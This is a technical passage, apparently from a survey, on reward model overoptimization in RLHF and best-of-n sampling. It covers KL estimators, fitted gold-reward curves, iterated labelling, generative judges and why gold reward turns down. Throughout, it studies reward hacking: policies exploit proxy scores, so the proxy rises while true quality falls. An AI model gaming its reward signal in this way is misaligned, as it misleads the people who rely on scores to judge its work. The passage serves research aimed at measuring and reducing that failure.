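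Researchers can estimate how the proxy score, but not the gold score, will behave beyond the pool. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, fit a normal curve to the upper tail of a small sample of scores and extrapolate the expected maximum to larger n. Their method predicts the proxy score used to select responses. The quality of those responses depends on how gold and proxy scores relate in the far tail, where a small sample provides little evidence.

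### The reinforcement learning arm

To apply more than about 10 nats of pressure, the experimenter has to train the policy. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses, the proxy scores them, and an update makes responses that scored higher than expected more probable and the rest less probable. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one round and still improve the training objective.

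Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common alternative, which gets its expectation from other responses to the same prompt. The set-up in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) is typical: eight responses per prompt, each with an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8) + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of a response gets the same advantage.

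Dividing by the spread also makes the effective strength of a KL penalty nearly independent of the proxy's overall scale, since doubling all of the proxy's scores leaves the advantages almost unchanged. But it also inflates small differences. A group split between scores of 0.50 and 0.52 trains the policy about as strongly as one split between 1 and 3. If an adapted proxy gives Korean responses nearly identical scores, GRPO will still train on those small differences at full strength.

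During training, the experimenter saves the policy at intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts, and both the proxy and the gold model score the answers. Checkpoints cannot share a common pool of responses, because each writes its own, and every proxy needs its own training run. With 20 checkpoints per run, 500 prompts, two proxies and five seeds, the gold model must score 100,000 answers, which is a modest number. The ten training runs use most of the compute.

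### Estimating KL divergence during training

No formula in n exists for a trained policy, so researchers sample responses from the current policy π and average the log-ratio

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

A response with a log-probability of −40 under the trained policy and −52 under the initial one contributes 12 nats to the estimate of the KL divergence. Some responses contribute negative amounts, so a small sample can give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative.

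Many software libraries avoid negative estimates by using an estimator called K3, which averages $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho = \pi_0/\pi$. This quantity is never below zero, and the added term $\rho - 1$ has an expected value of zero in theory. K3 works well while the two policies are close, but these experiments deliberately drive them apart. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the problem on GPT-2, a small language model, after training it to write positive film reviews. The KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response for each of 512 prompts, the plain average of $-\log \rho$ had a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained policy occasionally wrote a negative review that the initial policy found far more probable, and that single huge $\rho$ then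 dominated the K3 average.

Amini and colleagues recommend computing the divergence exactly at each token, over the whole vocabulary, and summing along the sampled response. This cut the standard deviation to 0.11 with hardly any extra computation. The plain average is good enough for the axis of a gold-reward curve, but K3 is not.

### What a KL penalty does

With a KL penalty of fixed coefficient β, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Once training reaches this policy, the policy stops changing, and further steps add no optimization pressure.

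Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made a run level off sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run passed through, so it affected gold reward much as early stopping would. The penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence without measurably raising gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Their main runs therefore had no penalty. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it is weak evidence that a penalty never helps.

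β is a poor measure of optimization pressure because its effect depends on how the code applies the penalty, so two papers can report the same β but restrain the policy quite differently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of building the penalty into training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient and stable training. Adding the same quantity to the loss gave a gradient that averages zero, so it imposed no penalty, and some of those runs became unstable. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, although K3's gradient is biased there, but collapsed with K3 in the reward.

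Two penalties with the same coefficient may restrain different things. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* both use a coefficient of 0.04, but the penalty in the first measures distance from the policy that wrote the latest batch instead of the initial policy. It therefore limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it can eventually move from the initial policy. Such a penalty can still be essential. Without it, the GRPO runs in *Target Policy Optimization* got worse over training when the reward came only at the end. PPO contains a similar penalty implicitly. Gao and colleagues report that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than their explicit penalty, and say they don't know why.

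### How reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ

Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward rose and fell at higher KL under PPO than under best-of-n. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already reported a similar pattern with human judges. At equal average reward, people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was further from its starting point. Both studies calculate KL for best-of-n with a formula that can overstate it but never understate it, so the true difference is at least as large as the reported one.

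The two methods also differ in how KL divergence from the initial policy grows. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from where the previous one ended, and Gao and colleagues saw KL divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. One would expect this if the policy drifts steadily in one direction, because the KL divergence between nearby distributions grows with the square of the distance between them. If the KL divergence is 1 nat after 100 steps, it would be about 4 nats after 200 and about 9 after 300. This squared relationship is also why their fitted curves use the square root of KL divergence as the measure of distance.

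PPO's extra KL divergence probably comes from how it optimizes rather than from the goal itself. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified language model, that best-of-n comes close to the ideal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as responses get long. A perfect optimizer would therefore match best-of-n. Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty did not reward PPO for keeping the divergence low.

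Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike, though not identical, when gold reward is plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher than best-of-n's. An adaptation method that helps under best-of-n may well help under PPO too, but the n at which its advantage disappears can't be converted into a KL divergence at which PPO should stop.

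### Choosing an axis

KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including those that affect neither reward model's score. Suppose the initial policy starts half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always choose "Sure". This change adds 0.69 nats, slightly more than best-of-4 does, and may leave both scores unchanged. Ten independent changes of this kind would add more than best-of-1,000 does.

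Length has a similar effect, since the KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. At a constant 0.01 nats per token, the growth from 218 to 847 tokens that Wang and colleagues observed would raise the total from 2.2 to 8.5 nats. KL values reported per token therefore can't be compared directly with values reported per response.

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Raising the frequency of a harmful response from 0.01% of answers to 1% requires less than 0.04 nats of divergence.

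| Axis | Suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| n | Two proxies ranking the same pool | How far each policy really moved |
| Measured KL divergence | Two proxies under the same training algorithm | Movement unrelated to reward, and the time it took |
| Training steps | Cost, and when to stop | Differences in speed, and steps that add no pressure because a penalty has halted the policy |
| Proxy score | Best-of-n against reinforcement learning with one proxy | Differences between proxies in what a point of score is worth |

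Under best-of-n, n is the natural axis for comparing an adapted proxy with its baseline. Under reinforcement learning, the main plot should use measured KL divergence and a second should use training steps, because the two plots can rank the proxies differently. Suppose the adapted proxy gives higher gold reward at every KL divergence, but its policy moves away from the initial policy faster. After 400 steps, the baseline's policy might be at 9 nats and near its peak gold reward, while the adapted proxy's policy is at 16 nats and well past its own peak. Someone who trains for a fixed 400 steps would then get a worse policy from the adapted proxy, even though it is the better reward model.

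## Fitting the gold-reward curve and finding what moves it

A measured gold-reward curve is a series of noisy points. Fitting a formula to them estimates where gold reward peaks and how high, and shows how the peak moves when the proxy is larger or trained on more data. Gao and colleagues proposed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning in 2022, and later studies still start from them.

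### Two formulas and their peaks

Both formulas measure distance from the initial policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is gold reward on a scale where the initial policy scores 0. The coefficient α governs the rise and β the bend that eventually turns the curve down. (This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient that shares its letter.)

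The gold reward peaks where the curve's slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that distance, the bracketed term in the formula, α − β log d, equals β, so the peak's height is βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
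| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Where gold reward is back at 0 | 4 times the peak's KL divergence | About 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

In the original paper, the caption to a plot of maximum best-of-n gold scores gives the formula as α/(2β), but that is the location of the peak. The height of the peak is α²/(4β).

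Both formulas are linear in α and β, so ordinary least squares can fit them. The experimenter regresses gold reward on d and d² for best-of-n, or on d and d log d for reinforcement learning, with no intercept. If the measurements stop well before the downturn, the peak is an extrapolation, and a small change in one measurement can move it a lot. Suppose the gold reward is 0.85 at d = 1 and 1.40 at d = 2, which correspond to roughly best-of-6 and best-of-150. Then α is 1.00 and β is 0.15, and the predicted peak is 1.67 at 11 nats. If the measurement at d = 2 had been 1.36 instead, the predicted peak would be 1.53 at 9 nats, and the best n would fall from about 180,000 to about 22,000.

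### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This was a fair test, though the 60-fold increase in n raises d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement-learning formula was easier because they had already seen complete runs when they chose it. They then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and predicted the rest.

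The reinforcement-learning formula also can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope finite but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient. The best fits had a small γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law nearly reproduced the logarithmic formula.

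Having only two coefficients also limits the shapes a curve can take. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), summarizing an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, lists three alternatives to the usual rise and fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The best-of-n formula can produce all three if its coefficients can be negative. The reinforcement-learning formula with a positive β always starts with a rise, so it can't describe a proxy that makes the policy worse from the first step, which could happen when a proxy is applied to a distant target domain. With a positive β, both formulas eventually fall without limit, so neither fits the plateau that Wang and colleagues observed.

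It is also unclear how much the logarithm matters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods. These methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The researchers tested them on summarizing Reddit posts and measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the outputs with reference summaries. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support using the square root but don't show whether d or log d fits better.

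The proxy scores could not be fitted well. Under best-of-n they look linear in d but bend slightly, and a linear fit worked poorly. For both optimization methods, fits to the early part of the proxy curve systematically underestimated the later part. This is unfortunate because the proxy score is the only curve developers can always see in real training.

Coefficients from different papers are comparable only if the papers measured distance in the same way. For PPO runs, Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergence by averaging half the squared log-ratio between the two policies. This works for small shifts but can overestimate large ones. If every response had a log-ratio of 12, for example, applying the formula to whole responses would give 72 nats instead of 12, and a d of 8.5 instead of 3.5.

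### What moves the coefficients

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew.

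Lowering β changes the peak much more under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, because the reinforcement-learning formula for the peak has β inside an exponential. With α = 1 and β = 0.40, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 20 nats with a gold reward of 1.79. Cutting β by a tenth moves the peak to 35 nats and raises its gold reward to 2.13, a gain of 19%. Under best-of-n, the same cut raises the peak gold reward by 11% and the KL divergence at the peak by 23%. Small errors in a fitted β are magnified in the same way, so a reinforcement-learning peak outside the measured range should have wide error bars.

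More training data also reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss might be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this when they plotted validation loss against gold score at n = 1,000.

Policy size made less difference than they expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. Repeating the comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results. If this holds generally, an experimenter can compare proxies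 on a small policy and expect a larger one to peak at about the same KL divergence, but two policy sizes are weak evidence that it does.

Rafailov and colleagues did find a strong size effect. Their 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while their 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. The two findings are compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as its own implicit reward model, so enlarging the policy enlarges the proxy too.

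### Repeated rounds of labelling

Developers often interrupt training to collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what this gains. Split a total distance d into k rounds, each covering d/k, and add up the gold reward:

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

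The gain over a single round is βd log k. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, meaning each round starts from the previous round's policy and keeps moving away from the initial one.

Adding β log k to α multiplies both the distance and the height of the peak by k. Taken literally, this means four rounds would reach four times the peak gold reward of one round, and the gold reward at any fixed distance would grow without limit as rounds were added. This implausible result comes from the curve's infinite slope at the origin, since many short rounds would use only the steepest part of the curve. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left its assumptions for later testing.

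*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The best approach was to train each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its initial weights. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. However, the gains shrank from round to round, and most methods improved little after the third.

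Runs that continued from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that handled data the same way but started fresh each time improved in every round. The formula's assumption of constant coefficients also looks doubtful, since the proxies became more robust as labels accumulated. However, Wolf and colleagues trained well past the peak before relabelling, so each later round started from a damaged policy. Shorter rounds might come closer to the formula's prediction.

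### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues revisit a trend that was unclear in the 2022 experiments, arguing that the best achievable gold reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

Their theory treats optimization as a selection problem. It assumes a large stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. The policy must pick an admissible response using only the results of M comparisons that someone chose without knowing the prompt. Two things limit how far the gold reward of its pick can exceed the average.

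The KL budget K is one limit on the gain in reward. The highest of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it uses about log n nats. No other method can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations with K nats.

The other limit is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can at best find the top one among those 2pM. Measured in standard deviations of gold reward, the gain therefore satisfies

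$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this ceiling by taking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. When K and M are both large, picking the best admissible response from that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The law keeps the same form when labels are noisy, because the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the errors average out with enough comparisons.

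The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The theory doesn't explain overoptimization, because its proxy makes the best possible use of the data and has an average score equal to the true average reward. With such a proxy, gold reward levels off when the data run out but never falls. The downturn in real curves must come from proxies that don't meet these conditions.

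Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so their smallest training set covered only two prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same pool of responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each fit used ten proxies, a free intercept and a free slope. The table gives the R² of some of these fits.

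| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M because the two curves are almost the same over the range of the experiment. A straight line in log M through the end points of the √log M curve differs from it by at most 4% of the total rise. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a paired test found no significant difference between the two fits, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The evidence for √log M comes from the larger proxies with clean labels, where the test favored it (p = 0.002 for the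 4-billion-parameter proxy under tilting).

Even that evidence may be flawed, because the search for the peak stopped at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. If the best-trained proxies were still improving there, the experiment recorded their peaks too low, which would bend the top of the curve in a way that makes a square root fit better. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. In the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, they were skewed towards low values.

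The choice makes little practical difference. Increasing M tenfold beyond 300,000 should add about 30% of the rise already seen if the rise follows √log M, and about 37% if it follows log M. Returns diminish quickly either way, and half of the rise in the √log M fit is complete by about 10,000 comparisons. Losing most of a dataset still matters, though. If importance weighting left the equivalent of 1,500 pairs out of 50,000, the loss under the √log M law would be more than half of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

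The close fit also casts doubt on the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons from the 2022 experiments. About three of the ten proxies trained on fewer than that, and a sudden jump among them would have lowered R² below the observed 0.992.

### Judges that write their verdicts

All the proxies described so far output a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied proxies that read two responses and state which is better. Some gave only the answer, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

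The task was creative writing. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair labelled as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled other story pairs, which were used to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the labels, and the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict.

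Raychev and colleagues then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was updated based on the verdict. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with those of other policies. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

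The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak Gold Elo in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak Gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
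| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

More training could make a judge more accurate but worse to train a policy against. A reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Some runs showed the usual overoptimization. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at a Gold Elo of 803 after 320 steps. By step 460, its Gold Elo had fallen to 501, while its rating from the training judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish, and those trained with answer-only judges lost 60.

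Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. In a fit to the 16 configurations, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with 136 more points of Gold Elo, averaged over a run's five best checkpoints, and doubling the size of the policy with 176 more. For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119. However, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

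Policy size also affected when gold reward peaked. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect, but they measured the peak in KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

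The KL measurements are too unreliable to settle this. Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct the smoothing and other processing applied to the surviving values, some of which are negative, so they do not fit curves in d or name a safe KL budget. Weakening DPO's pull towards the initial policy by a factor of 50 raised peak Gold Elo from 357 to 1,122. Within the range they tried, less regularization was better, though the improvement was not perfectly steady.

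They are equally cautious about the size trends because the fit has six coefficients for 16 configurations, each trained once, and the gold evaluator itself picked the best checkpoints. The intervals in the table come only from resampling recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation from retraining. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

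The choice of gold evaluator is a more serious problem. It is an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the answer-only judges, and may share their preferences. Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare the best policies from two settings, one with 4-billion-parameter judges and one with 14-billion-parameter judges. Taken at face value, the Elo gaps imply that the answer-only policies should win about 69% of comparisons in the first setting and 82% in the second. They won 17 of 40 in the first and 25 of 40 in the second. The combined rate is 52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%, so the test doesn't confirm an overall advantage. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's top-rated stories began with the same line.

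## Why gold reward turns down

Every proxy makes errors, but many errors only slow the rise in gold reward. Gold reward falls only if the responses with the highest proxy scores are worse, on average, than responses that score slightly lower. Some kinds of noise can cause this, and so can a proxy that misjudges unusual responses.

### Noise that only slows the rise

Gao and colleagues begin with a simple model they call regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions, the average gold reward of responses with proxy score s is

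$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If both means are 0, the variance of X is 1 and the variance of Z is 0.5, the slope is 1/1.5, or two thirds. Responses with a proxy score of 3 then have an average gold reward of 2, and the remaining point is noise. Average gold reward always rises with proxy score, so this noise can't make the curve turn down.

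This proxy ranks about 80% of pairs correctly. Best-of-1,000 selects responses with an average proxy score of 3.97 and an average gold reward of 2.65. A perfect proxy would reach an average gold reward of 3.24. An adaptation that halved the noise variance would add 0.08 to gold reward at best-of-4 and 0.25 at best-of-1,000. If noise of this kind were the only problem, the gain from adaptation would grow with optimization pressure.

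*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that gold reward never declines under best-of-n if the error is independent of gold reward and the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal noise meets the second condition, as do some other distributions. Gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments, so their proxies' errors must have failed at least one of the two conditions.

### Heavy-tailed error

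A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that independent, heavy-tailed error can undo the whole gain in gold reward. They keep only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of these responses returns to its starting value if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of gold reward. This happens because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors, so they provide almost no evidence of quality.

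Gui and colleagues work out the limits for best-of-n when gold reward has a lowest and a highest possible value:

| Independent error | Average gold reward as n grows without limit | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The highest possible value | Keeps rising |
| Laplace | A value between the initial average and the highest | Rises to a plateau |
| Student-t, Pareto or log-normal | The initial average | Falls back after any early gain |

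With Student-t errors, gold reward must eventually return to its initial average, but the return can be slow. In simulations up to n = 512, gold reward always turned down when the errors had six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512.

Heavy tails can also make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produced them once in a thousand responses would have an average score at least 10 points higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original policy. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Best-of-n can't target the tail with so little divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows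 that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the expected proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. That bound covers only the proxy score, and gold reward can still return to its starting value.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat scores that were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

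### When bad responses have noisier scores

If heavy tails don't explain the downturn in the 2022 experiments, the most likely remaining cause is error that depends on gold reward. Kwa and colleagues favor this explanation, suggesting that high-error responses may have features that lower their gold reward.

Even normal noise can produce a downturn if it is larger for bad responses than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the proxy scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best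 right one at about $n^{\star}$ responses, where

$$\log n^{\star} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

This estimate of the peak is rough and very sensitive to the standard deviations. If right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25, $n^{\star}$ is about 3,000. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers $n^{\star}$ to about 7.

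Noise that varies with the level of gold reward can push gold reward below its starting value, unlike independent heavy-tailed noise. Gui and colleagues show that, when the noise is normal, best-of-n selects responses from the level of gold reward with the noisiest proxy scores as n grows. In one simulation with gold rewards between −1.73 and 1.73, average gold reward fell by 1.94 from its peak and ended below the average for random selection. In one of the settings where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

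Gold reward can turn down even when the error doesn't favor bad responses on average. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean receive normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the rest receive none. As the score threshold rises, the average gold reward above it rises to 0.74, falls to 0.31 and then slowly rises towards 1. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 0. Among the responses that receive noise, those with higher gold reward are still more likely to pass the threshold. The example still supports their point, because unbiased, light-tailed error produces a downturn.

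### Failure outside the training distribution

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the training data fails on the responses that optimization finds. For example, length may indicate quality among ordinary answers but not among answers five times as long.

When the initial policy also wrote the training pairs, best-of-n selects from the same distribution that produced those pairs. The selected responses can be "outside the training distribution" only in the sense that they are too rare for the pairs to cover well. Reinforcement learning can go further, because the trained policy can often produce responses that the initial policy would almost never write.

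Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this explanation by penalizing unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to grade-school mathematics problems. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unusual, so they subtracted the network's error from the reward model's score. With the plain reward model, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

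This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Selecting the most typical response, without using the reward model's score, gave 80.3% at n = 512. Typical answers are evidently more often correct on these problems, so the penalty may help by adding a second signal of quality as well as by removing the reward model's errors.

A change in the proxy's input can also create a downturn, even when the responses stay the same. Gui and colleagues used a reward model from the Tulu 3 project to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no clear downturn when the model was given both question and answer, but with only the answer, it peaked at best-of-4 then fell 6 percentage points by best-of-256. Putting a placeholder in the question's position largely removed the decline, so the missing question wasn't the whole cause. The unfamiliar chat format may have mattered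 more.

### Can α and β separate the causes?

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients of their fitted curves, α and β, as reflecting different causes. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, the square root of KL divergence, so they attribute the amount by which α falls below that line's slope to noise, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

In the normal-noise model, the expected best of n normal draws is nearly proportional to d, at 1.28 times d for n = 2 and 1.33 times d for n = 1,000. Gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so it is also nearly proportional to d, and noise lowers α while leaving β near zero.

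With other kinds of error, α and β don't separate the two causes as clearly. Independent heavy-tailed noise turns the curve down, as does normal noise that is larger for bad responses. In a fit, both effects would appear in β, even if every response resembled the training data. A proxy that misjudges unusual responses from the outset would also flatten the early part of the curve, so some of that extremal error would appear in α. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β for larger proxies as greater robustness, which is reasonable, but β would also fall if larger proxies had less noise on bad responses. Because β only describes how strongly the curve bends, identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

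Some of that evidence is already in the shared pool of responses. As Gui and colleagues suggest, the experimenter can take the responses with low gold reward and plot the logarithm of the share scoring above each proxy score. The line bends downward for normal error, becomes straight for Laplace error and flattens out for heavy-tailed error. Comparing the spread of these responses' proxy scores with the spread for high-gold responses shows whether the low-gold ones have noisier scores. To test for extremal Goodhart, the experimenter can use a measure like that of Yu and colleagues to check whether the selected responses become less typical around the peak.

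### The four shapes of a best-of-n curve

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The gold-reward curve is then

$$R(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

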